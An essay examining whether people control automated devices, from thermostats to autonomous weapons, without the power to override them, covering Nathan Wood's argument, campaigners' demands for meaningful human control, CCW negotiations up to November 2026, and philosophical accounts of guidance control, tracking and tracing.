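# Human control over automated devices without the power to override them, from thermostats to autonomous weapons

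## The thermostat argument and its terms

Many devices work alone once somebody has switched them on. A heating system holds a house at one temperature through the night, and a guided missile steers itself after launch. Philosophers, lawyers and military planners disagree about what it takes for a person to control such a device, and in particular whether control requires an override, the power to stop or redirect the device once it is operating. They disagree most sharply about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

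On one common view, control includes the power to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, broadly defines "meaningful human control", this debate's usual term for control of the required degree and kind, as direct oversight and intervention by an operator. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology rejects that view. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published online in November 2025, Wood (2026) argues that the deployer, the person who decides to put a weapon into operation and sets its limits, can control it even if nobody can call it back. One of his main examples is the thermostat in his office.

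### What the person sets and what the device does

Wood sets the thermostat to 72°F, about 22°C. Engineers call this number the set point. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the device compares the reading with the set point. If the room is too cold, the device switches on the furnace, which is the actuator, the part that changes something in the world. The room warms up, the sensor registers the change, and the device switches the furnace off. This return of the result to the input is called feedback. Most household thermostats can only turn the heat fully on or fully off, so they leave a small margin to keep the furnace from switching every few seconds. The heat might come on at 71°F and go off at 73°F, so the room temperature drifts around 72°F.

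A timer, unlike a thermostat, runs a boiler for an hour whether the house is freezing or already hot, because it doesn't measure the temperature. It therefore controls the boiler but not the temperature of the house.

A person makes only a few choices about a thermostat, and makes them early. Somebody picked the furnace and the wall for the sensor. Wood picks the temperature and leaves the system on. The device then makes all the particular changes, starting the furnace at ten past three, stopping it twelve minutes later and starting it again before four. Wood picks none of those moments and could not list them afterwards. He has set a rule that links temperature to heating, and how much the furnace runs depends on the weather, so the same setting may burn several times as much fuel on a bitter night as on a mild one. He does not need to predict the weather, because feedback corrects for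 it.

*When does a control system compute?* (2026), a paper on the theory of control systems, treats a driver who turns a car's heater knob by hand as part of the control system, together with the heating and the air in the car. The driver feels the cold, compares it with what would be comfortable and turns the knob. A thermostat takes over the comparing and the turning, but Wood still counts the adjustments as his own because they come from a mechanism he controls.

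### In, on and off the loop

The circuit from sensor to actuator and back is a control loop, and military writers have borrowed the word "loop" to describe where a person stands in relation to a weapon. *Humanwashing* (2026) points to what may be one of the earliest drawings of the idea, by the engineer Sheridan and colleagues. The drawing shows a loop of sensor and actuator that runs without a human, as in a thermostat, and an extra circuit through which a person can monitor, operate or reprogram the system.

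Wood follows the military usage. A person is in the loop if he or she has a direct part in the system's decisions. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself but the person can override it throughout. A system is off the loop if nobody can guide or override it after deployment. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) divide the same ground more finely, into five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
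2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects and a person must approve.
4. A program selects and attacks under the supervision of a person who can override its choices and abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals fixed at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 are ways of being in the loop, and level 4 is on the loop. Level 5 is not necessarily off the loop, because "no further human involvement" describes a device that everybody leaves alone, and somebody might still be able to stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition that leaves the same possibility open, of weapons that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Wood's definition is stricter, as is the one in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz,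 2015), under which humans are *unable* to intervene. Since Wood's argument is about devices that nobody can stop, "off the loop" has to mean that nobody can intervene.

The same slippage affects the word "oversight". Contemporaneous oversight means that a person watches a device while it operates. It often goes together with an override, but either can exist without the other. A crew might follow a missile on a screen with no means of turning it. A homeowner asleep upstairs isn't watching the thermostat but can still get up and turn the dial.

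*Humanwashing* objects to all talk of a human in, on or next to "the loop" because it gives readers little information about what anybody actually controls or oversees. That seems right, and Wood partly agrees, pointing out that an operator who presses the release button may understand neither the machine nor the situation. But officials still think in these terms. In April 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine to envision a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays a Bloomberg report from June of that year. The revised doctrine also says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

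### Automatic and autonomous devices

Scharre and Horowitz explain how the word "autonomous" can make a thermostat seem too simple to group with autonomous weapons. People use the word to describe both a machine's relation to its human controller and the machine's complexity, which vary independently. On the scale of complexity, an automatic device gives a simple mechanical response to its surroundings, as a toaster, a tripwire or an old mechanical thermostat does. A programmable thermostat follows more elaborate rules, and Scharre and Horowitz call it automated. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict from the code. Here the example is the Nest thermostat, which learns its owner's habits.

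Wood counts all of these, whether mechanical or computerized, with or without AI. He defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without a person, not by how sophisticated its mechanism is. This is reasonable for his purpose. Whether anyone can stop a device does not depend on its complexity, so a demand for an override, if it is about control as such, ought to apply to crude devices as much as to sophisticated ones. For readers who still find the thermostat too "dumb", he offers a version that learns how warm its user feels.

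A drawback of this broad definition is that governments do not classify weapons this way. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, contrasts it with a British definition on which an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which may be more than any existing system can do. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is closer to Wood, but it excludes mines and counts some weapons that an operator can override as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on the term. Scharre and Horowitz think that a definition which covers wide swathes of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because it misses what is new. If they are right, then even if Wood shows that people control mines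 and homing missiles, he has not shown that they control the weapons that worry his opponents.

### The argument in four steps

Wood does not number his premises. Set out in order, they come to this:

1. People control thermostats and similar artifacts without watching them and without being able to override them while they run.
2. What gives people this control is competent choice, setting and limitation: they know the device, decide when to use it, set it and restrict what it can do.
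3. A deployer can do all of this with an autonomous weapon.
4. So the lack of an override is not in itself a lack of control.

Wood concludes only that the lack of an override does not settle whether a weapon is under human control. He does not claim that every weapon off the loop is under control, and he says he is not arguing in favor of such weapons, which other moral and legal principles may still forbid.

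Archery gives premise 2 some independent support. An arrow in flight is off the loop, since the archer can no longer correct it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) still credits an expert archer with meaningful control, because the archer sets up the shot with skill, senses the changing wind and releases during a lull. The archer exercises all of this control before the arrow leaves the bow. The paper adds that control over a projectile also depends on how long it takes from the decision to the outcome, and on what might change in between. This qualification matters more for autonomous weapons than for arrows. Wood accepts that more distance in space or time will call for more precautions, but he denies that distance alone removes control.

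The argument relies most on premise 3, and the thermostat example makes it look stronger than it is, because a thermostat measures what its owner cares about, the temperature. Wood's imagined anti-tank weapon detects radar returns, engine noise and ground vibrations, but its deployer cares about enemy tanks. The argument then depends on how well those readings correlate with the presence of enemy tanks where the weapon operates, and a person has to judge that beforehand.

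The premises rest on two assumptions. One is that the states and companies that build and use these systems act in good faith, meaning they are at least trying to obey the law, including the duty under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Wood assumes this because rules of any kind are pointless for people who mean to ignore them. That is fair, but good faith comes in degrees, and a sincere commander in a hurry may set looser limits than the argument needs.

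The other assumption is that machines execute processes and do not decide anything. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), similarly argues that an autonomous weapon is at heart a computer running software that humans wrote, and that humans exercise control through its control system. Many people who worry about machines "deciding who lives and dies" would dispute the assumption. But even if it is true, it only rules out the machine as the controller and does not show that a human is in control. A rockslide decides nothing either, and perhaps nobody controls it. Wood recognises this, since he says that merely deploying a system is not enough and that "competence is key". The argument therefore depends on premise 2.

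He also excludes systems that keep learning in the field, and calls human control over the program a "crucial assumption". The exclusion also applies to his own learning thermostat if that device keeps adjusting its model of the user while in use.

### Does a thermostat really lack an override?

Premise 1 is open to challenge because anyone in Wood's office can get up and turn the thermostat down, so an ordinary thermostat is not off the loop in the strict sense of the term. Scharre and Horowitz correctly observe that a thermostat works without supervision or intervention when its owner leaves the house, but the owner can still intervene after a delay, by driving back or asking a neighbor with a key. The everyday case therefore shows only that people control a thermostat without *watching* it, which is compatible with the view that control consists in the standing power to step in.

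So the argument needs a thermostat that nobody can change. Wood supplies one almost in passing: suppose that, for whatever reason, he can change the setting only early in the morning. He maintains that the thermostat is still under his control for the rest of the day, and that if the temperature turns out badly for a visitor whose needs he forgot, he has failed in a duty and has not lost control. (The owner could still open a window or cut the power, so the example also has to rule these out.)

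Suppose two identical offices are both at 72°F on the same day, one with an ordinary dial and the other with a dial that locks at eight in the morning. Nobody touches either dial, so the furnaces run for the same number of minutes and the rooms stay equally warm. It would be strange to say that only one owner controlled the temperature at three in the afternoon, when the same choice produced the same result through the same mechanism. This supports Wood's view. An opponent could answer that the first owner went on controlling the room by leaving the dial alone, since she would have turned it had she felt cold, while the second was merely lucky that she never needed to change it. The comparison shows that an unused override makes no difference to what happens, but it is less clear from the example whether it makes a difference to who is in control. Intuitions about a dial with such an odd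 lock are also probably weaker than intuitions about a normal one.

The thermostat's lock is also temporary, so the owner can correct a bad setting the next morning and learn a little about the system. The operator of a weapon on a one-way flight has no later chance to correct a mistake. Real devices are therefore a better test than an altered thermostat, and they differ a good deal in what they still allow a person to do.

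| Artifact | Does anyone watch it while it operates? | Can anyone intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Usually not | Yes, at the dial, at any time |
| Locked thermostat | Usually not | Not at the dial, until the next morning |
| Fire sprinkler | Usually not | Yes, at the water valve, though often only after the water has started |
| Airbag | People are present, but it inflates too fast for them to follow | No |
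| Fire-and-forget missile | Sometimes | No, the crew cannot recall it |
| Mine | Usually not | Not once something trips it, though a clearance team can remove it before then |

The missile is the most useful of the six for Wood because its lack of an override is not contrived and every major military uses missiles of this sort. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes how a pilot uses one against an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot studies radar data, altitude, speed and identification signals, and decides that this aircraft, or this group, is a proper target. Some missiles then fly to a point in space before they switch on their seeker, the sensor that finds the target. The pilot times and places the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be within the seeker's view when it switches on. After launch, the pilot can do nothing more.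 Few people would say that the pilot has no control over the weapon, so the missile gives premise 1 the support that the office thermostat could not. Scharre also warns against setting a standard of control so high that weapons nobody objects to would fail it.

But the pilot has chosen the target. The Department of Defense therefore classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. Scharre compares them with the Israeli Harpy, which flies over a wide area searching for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its criteria. The person who launches it believes that there are radars somewhere below but does not know which of them it will strike. Its seeker may be much the same as an ordinary anti-radar missile's, but the Harpy stays up longer, probably has a wider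 field of view, and strikes a particular radar based on what it detects. Premise 3 therefore has to hold for the Harpy but not for the missile.

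## The demand that a person be able to intervene

Campaigners against autonomous weapons would deny that the person who launches a Harpy controls what it does. Their case goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper by Article 36, a British organization that works on weapons law. According to Wood, Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in that paper.

The paper was a reply to the British government. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, provided its control system properly assessed the legal principles. Both statements can be true if setting a machine's mission parameters counts as controlling it. Article 36 replied that people would set some parameters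 for any autonomous weapon, but that this alone was clearly not enough, and it wanted human control over "individual attacks".

Article 36 then set out what such control would require. The people planning an attack need information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects in that area and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act. The people who weighed the information and carried out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

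This list does not include a power to stop an attack. Article 36 says the list may be incomplete, so it may have wanted such a power too, but everything on the list applies before the attack, at launch or after the event. A pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile at an aircraft she has identified can meet all of it. The Harpy does worse, for a reason unrelated to overrides. Whoever launches it cannot know why a particular radar was selected as a target, because none has been selected yet.

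### From starting an attack to reversing it

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats by Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff, introduces the power to intervene. Roff and Moyes start from two judgments that they expect most people to share. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompted it, with no understanding of the situation, has no substantive control. They argue that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if its users understand the device, the purpose and the setting, and if somebody is accountable for the result.

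Roff and Moyes also ask for "timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention". A person has to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Some weapons may then work too fast for any human to follow, but they should still have a feature that allows intervention by "another system, process, or human", within anything from picoseconds to days. Taken literally, intervention by a missile's own self-destruct mechanism would count. But they later call it key that "a person or persons" be capable of action and intervention. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because an off-the-loop weapon with an automatic cut-off could satisfy the first but not the second.

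Roff and Moyes are firmer about when a human has to exercise judgment. They argue that control belongs at the tactical level of war, the lowest level at which the law requires human judgment, and that an autonomous weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. A general's order from headquarters to destroy all enemy radars in a province would not meet this requirement, however carefully it was worded.

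Human Rights Watch came closest to demanding an override outright. Its memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic for the same round of talks in April 2016, calls for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Human Rights Watch answered that "control" was more likely to ensure that humans can reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack. The memorandum makes this point only in passing, while comparing the connotations of the two words, and doesn't develop it into a standard, though it also says a commander in control should be able to prevent unlawful attacks.

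The memorandum cites precedents from the law on mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, and Human Rights Watch infers that human control is the reason for the distinction. That seems right for this treaty, but the memorandum's other mine example supports its case less well. The Hague Convention of 1907 allowed unanchored contact mines at sea if they became harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. The drafters treated a drifting mine as out of control, which Wood would dispute, but they tolerated it for up to an hour and relied on a limit built into the mine beforehand.

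### Should every weapon meet the same standard?

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted their five-level scale from one by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. The two scales differ most at level 4, where Sharkey gives the supervisor only a restricted time to veto the program's choice, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's supervisor keeps the power to override and abort. Sharkey's wording makes it clearer why an override might be worth little, since someone with eight seconds to veto a strike can intervene but has hardly any chance to find out whether to do so. Sharkey considers level 4 unacceptable for this reason, so he wants more than an override.

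In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one level of human control can be right for every case, and propose that the required level vary with the weapon and the circumstances of its use. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles in a town pose different risks, and a rule strict enough for the drone may make the gun useless. Whatever the level, the humans involved have to be able to help prevent a malfunctioning weapon from striking indiscriminately, bear legal responsibility, and make sure that moral agents make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

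Amoroso and Tamburrini combine this flexibility with a cautious default. Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, the stricter levels apply unless states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon or use. Wood also lets the precautions vary with the weapon and the place, but he leaves the deployer to work out what they should be. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, a commander could not decide for himself that good planning makes up for a missing override. The drawback is that states would have to negotiate a list of exceptions, and a sensible use of a weapon might stay forbidden for years because it had not been listed.

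### Wood's charge of a ban in disguise

Wood regards the strict version of the demand as a "ban in disguise". Many people on both sides of the debate accept that nobody should use an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. If such control means that a person takes part in each individual attack, no weapon off the loop can ever qualify, however well its deployer knows it and however tightly he limits it. The strict demand therefore bans these weapons while appearing only to test how people use them.

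He adds that the test would condemn weapons that few people object to. Anti-missile systems, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at a tank, often work without a human in or on the loop, and some defensive cyber tools must act independently of human oversight to be useful. The test could also condemn weapons with almost no autonomy. Some munitions scatter their payload over an area or split into several warheads with separate targets. If each warhead that lands is an "individual attack", then the crew that fired the weapon didn't control those attacks either, because it could not foresee the exact conditions when the payload dispersed.

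Missile defense does count against requiring a human to approve every interception. But Wood's claim that critics have failed to appreciate this is unfair to Article 36. Its 2013 paper mentions ship-mounted anti-missile systems and "sensor-fuzed" weapons, which fire when their own sensors detect a target. Article 36 explains that the case for using them lawfully is that the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where or for how long it operates. That is close to Wood's account of control. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be, a complaint Wood could share.

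Human Rights Watch's memorandum also openly asks states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and maintains that only a prohibition can guarantee human control. Wood concedes in a note that these groups call for a ban openly, so his remaining objection is to how they argue for it. If "control" simply means human involvement in each attack, the lack of control isn't a further reason to ban weapons that operate without such involvement. The case for a ban would then have to rest on the memorandum's other arguments: that machines cannot respect human dignity, that the law of war calls for human judgment, and that nobody could be held liable for what the weapon does.

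The campaign's position has also moved since 2016. In the joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots ask for a treaty that prohibits certain autonomous weapons and regulates others, rather than one that bans the whole class.

In 2024, Roff denied that meaningful human control had ever meant direct physical control. The 2016 briefing paper supports her. In it, Roff and Moyes ask how engineers can design for human control when parts of a system may operate "outside of human physical control", a question that would make no sense if human control meant physical control. So Wood's charge does apply to anyone who requires hands-on involvement in every strike, but fewer of his opponents require this than his article suggests.

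### What counts as one attack

Much of the dispute is over the legal meaning of "attack". The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians, but it doesn't define how large an attack can be. Wood cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary, under which an attack may be a larger concerted effort as well as a single strike, and he concludes that there is no legal basis for demanding control over each strike.

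But his opponents do not define an attack as a single strike. Article 36 allows that one attack may include several specific target objects, and Roff and Moyes accept that it can involve multiple uses of force against multiple targets. The problem with area weapons therefore follows from a definition that his opponents do not use. The two sides actually disagree about how large an attack may become before one human judgment no longer covers it.

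Suppose a commander sends a Harpy over a valley for one hour. She knows that the only radars there belong to an enemy air-defense battery and that no civilians live nearby. It is natural to call this one attack, even though the weapon might strike any of four radars. Now suppose she sends fifty Harpies over an entire country for a week to strike whatever radars switch on. If that still counts as one attack, she has met her legal duty by making a single judgment about places she has never considered and situations that do not yet exist.

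Roff and Moyes worry about this second case. As machines gain range and endurance, armies will be tempted to stretch the term "attack" from the tactical level to whole operations. Commanders will then know less about each place where force is used, and their duty to take precautions will shrink even though the law has not changed. Roff and Moyes therefore want the requirement of human control to keep "attack" at the tactical level. This argument is more persuasive than the remark about reversing decisions because it explains why a person would need to judge again. It also shows why states' promises to obey existing law are not enough.

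Their weakness is that they don't say how close together the targets must be or how long an attack can last. Article 36 comes closer to a usable test. It says control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that "require specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". By this test, a new attack begins when the circumstances call for a new judgment, however many warheads have landed. The Harpy over the valley stays within one attack, but it would begin another if it drifted toward a hospital that runs a similar radar.

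Wood could accept this test, since his limits on time and place are meant to confine a weapon to situations where the deployer's judgment still holds. The test requires the deployer to estimate how long her information will stay accurate, which she may get wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to call the weapon back. The law also obliges attackers to suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected, and no person can do that once a weapon is operating off the loop.

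### What official texts require

Diplomats have largely dropped the phrase "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found it too politicized. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair raised almost exactly Wood's question in 2025. He asked whether the new phrase acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

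The group's December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes close to answering yes. It would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It says states should ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control those effects, including by restricting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. States should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field for much the same reason.

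Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can recall would comply if it shut itself down after an hour. The draft therefore calls for limits set beforehand and treats an override as one of two acceptable safeguards.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of September 4 to 5, 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes it as non-binding and adds that Washington had sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but references to predictability,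 reliability, explainability and traceability were dropped after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch regrets this as a loss for the campaign. It is also a loss for Wood's position, because a deployer who cannot intervene later depends entirely on being able to predict what the weapon will do. If states accept weapons off the loop, predictability is the requirement they most need to keep.

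Two statements from the final day show how governments may read the result. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explains that a "specific group" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to strike, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. The pilot's missile and the Harpy differ in the same way. Turkey then stated for the record that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that they create no new legal standards. No other delegation spoke before the chair suspended the meeting, though silence at that hour is weak evidence of agreement.

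American policy also relies mainly on limits. The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's directive 3000.09 requires weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Under the directive, a system should keep its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it should break off or obtain further input from an operator. As Wood quotes the directive, autonomous weapons must also be readily understandable to trained operators, provide feedback on their status and come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating their functions. The deactivation procedure need not work after the weapon has been launched, so it does not guarantee an override. The directive also treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that it does not require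 all of them to have an override.

Since 2021, the ICRC's position has included both limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A Harpy aimed at military radars might satisfy the restriction on targets, but it would probably not meet the demand for timely intervention unless its operators could still call it off.

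### The decision of November 2026

The states party to the convention took up the experts' report at a Review Conference in Geneva that began on November 16. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favor of negotiating, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). But the convention makes decisions by consensus, and the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to a treaty.

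The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the new mandate calls for a group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

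## Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Some governments want someone to be able to stop a weapon, while others are content with limits set beforehand. The two positions rely on different ideas of control. Philosophers developed both ideas without weapons in mind, largely by thinking about people driving cars.

### Two drivers

In 1978 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci points out that on this view a person can guide something without ever intervening, but only if he is able to intervene.

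Frankfurt's example strongly supports the case for an override. Suppose the brakes and steering fail at the top of the hill, but the driver doesn't notice and the road is straight. The car rolls on exactly as before, but on Frankfurt's account the driver has stopped guiding it. By the same reasoning, the owner of the office dial that locks at eight in the morning stops guiding the temperature at eight. Frankfurt also looked for control at a different time from Wood. He wrote that whether movements are under a person's guidance is "not a matter of their antecedents", and setting a dial is an antecedent of everything the furnace does later.

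A thermostat's ability to correct itself is also not enough to show that its owner controls the furnace. Frankfurt called behavior purposive when it adjusts to offset forces that would otherwise throw it off course. Carter explains that the widening of a pupil as the light fades is purposive in this sense but isn't an action, because the person does not guide it. A furnace's starting when the air cools to 71°F fits the same description. Wood therefore has to explain why the furnace's corrections belong to the owner when the pupil's are not something the person does.

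Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses the example of driving a car to distinguish two kinds of control. A driver has guidance control insofar as he actually guides the car, and regulative control insofar as he also has the power to guide it somewhere else. People usually have both, but Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza separate them with the example of a learner in a dual-control car. The learner turns right. Her instructor lets her, but if she had begun to turn any other way, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself. She steers the car, yet she could not have made it go anywhere else. As Fischer (1999) puts it in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, a person can control her behavior without having control over it. If so, control does not require the power to bring about a different outcome, and this weakens much of the case for requiring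 an override.

The learner's case resembles one that Frankfurt described in 1969. A man named Black wants Jones to do something and stands ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci objects that this conflicts with the case of the coasting driver. If Black took over, Jones would have no guidance over what his body did, so by Frankfurt's later standard he would not be acting, any more than a policeman's baton acts. Jones could therefore have avoided doing it. The same objection applies to the learner, who could at least have made the instructor turn the car. But this alternative is very limited, because the car would have gone right whatever the learner did, whereas campaigners want an override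 that can prevent a strike.

The learner's case has a different drawback for Wood because the learner steers in real time, watching the bend and correcting the car when she feels it drift. Her case suggests that a person who is guiding a car doesn't need alternatives, but it gives no reason to think that a person who has gone home is guiding anything. The owner of a locked thermostat neither steers like the learner nor stands ready like the coasting driver.

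In his work on omissions, Fischer discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger who, out of laziness, decides not to light a backfire against an advancing blaze. Unknown to the ranger, the fuel has leaked away and the matches are lying in a puddle, so an attempt would have failed. Fischer and McIntyre agree that the ranger doesn't seem responsible for failing to start the backfire. Fischer ties responsibility for an omission to guidance control of that omission. Like the ranger, an owner who finds the dial locked at noon could not have succeeded by trying, so she has no guidance control over her failure to turn it up. Any control she has must come from what she did at eight.

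### What a setting causes

The American philosopher Fred Dretske used thermostats to distinguish two kinds of cause, and the distinction helps to describe what the owner did. The furnace came on at ten past three because the air had cooled to 71°F. Dretske called this kind of event a triggering cause. Cool air starts this furnace, rather than ringing a bell or doing nothing, because somebody wired the thermostat to the furnace. Dretske called this a structuring cause. The setting is also a structuring cause, because with the dial at 60°F the same cool air would not have started the furnace.

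The distinction explains how an owner can cause adjustments that she never hears of. The weather triggers them all afternoon, and her choice at eight determines how the furnace responds to each trigger. The distinction also separates the furnace from the pupil, since nobody chose how the eye would respond to light.

But a person can be a structuring cause without having control. The electrician who wired the thermostat ten years ago is a structuring cause of today's temperature but does not control it. Neither does a cleaner who changes the setting by knocking the dial with a mop handle. The owner differs from both because she set the dial to get a result, knew roughly what it does, and would have set it differently if she had wanted a different result. So a person who sets a device controls it only if the setting depends on their reasons.

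Fischer and Ravizza's theory includes a similar requirement. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarizes their notion of guidance control as two conditions. First, the mechanism that leads to an action must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would recognize strong reasons to act or refrain and lead the person to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but can't, fails this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the agent's own, meaning he has taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the coin.

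Wood relies on this theory but words it differently. He takes guidance control to mean that agents have reason-responsive control *over* the mechanisms that produce an outcome, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism *itself* to respond to reasons. A thermostat easily meets Wood's condition, since its owner responds to reasons when he sets it. It meets Fischer and Ravizza's only if the mechanism includes the owner, because a sensor and a switch respond only to temperature. Much of Wood's dispute with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stems from this difference.

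### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers of technology at Delft, wanted to turn guidance control into requirements engineers could design for. Like Roff and Moyes, they thought that requiring only a person in the loop was too weak. They instead proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which explicitly requires an override.

Tracking requires that a system's behavior respond to the relevant human moral reasons, so that if the reasons were different, the behavior would be too. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While you are making coffee, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same two players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match and switch off the television, sure that he has won. He does go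 on to win this year's final. Your belief is true and well supported, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you don't *know* that he won.

For a weapon that has to take account of children near a target, the test has one part about the world and another about reasons:

- If children were present, the system would register them, and if they were not, it would not.
- If the commander's moral reasons were different, for instance because the figures turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the system would behave differently.

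No sensor is perfect, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

A system can give good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to sort photographs of wolves and huskies and never made a mistake on new ones. It was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, Wood's imagined anti-tank weapon might perform perfectly until it first encounters a bulldozer, which it could mistake for a tank.

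Tracing requires that a system's behavior lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who meets two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. It isn't enough for two people to meet one condition each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, the weapon is not under meaningful human control, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

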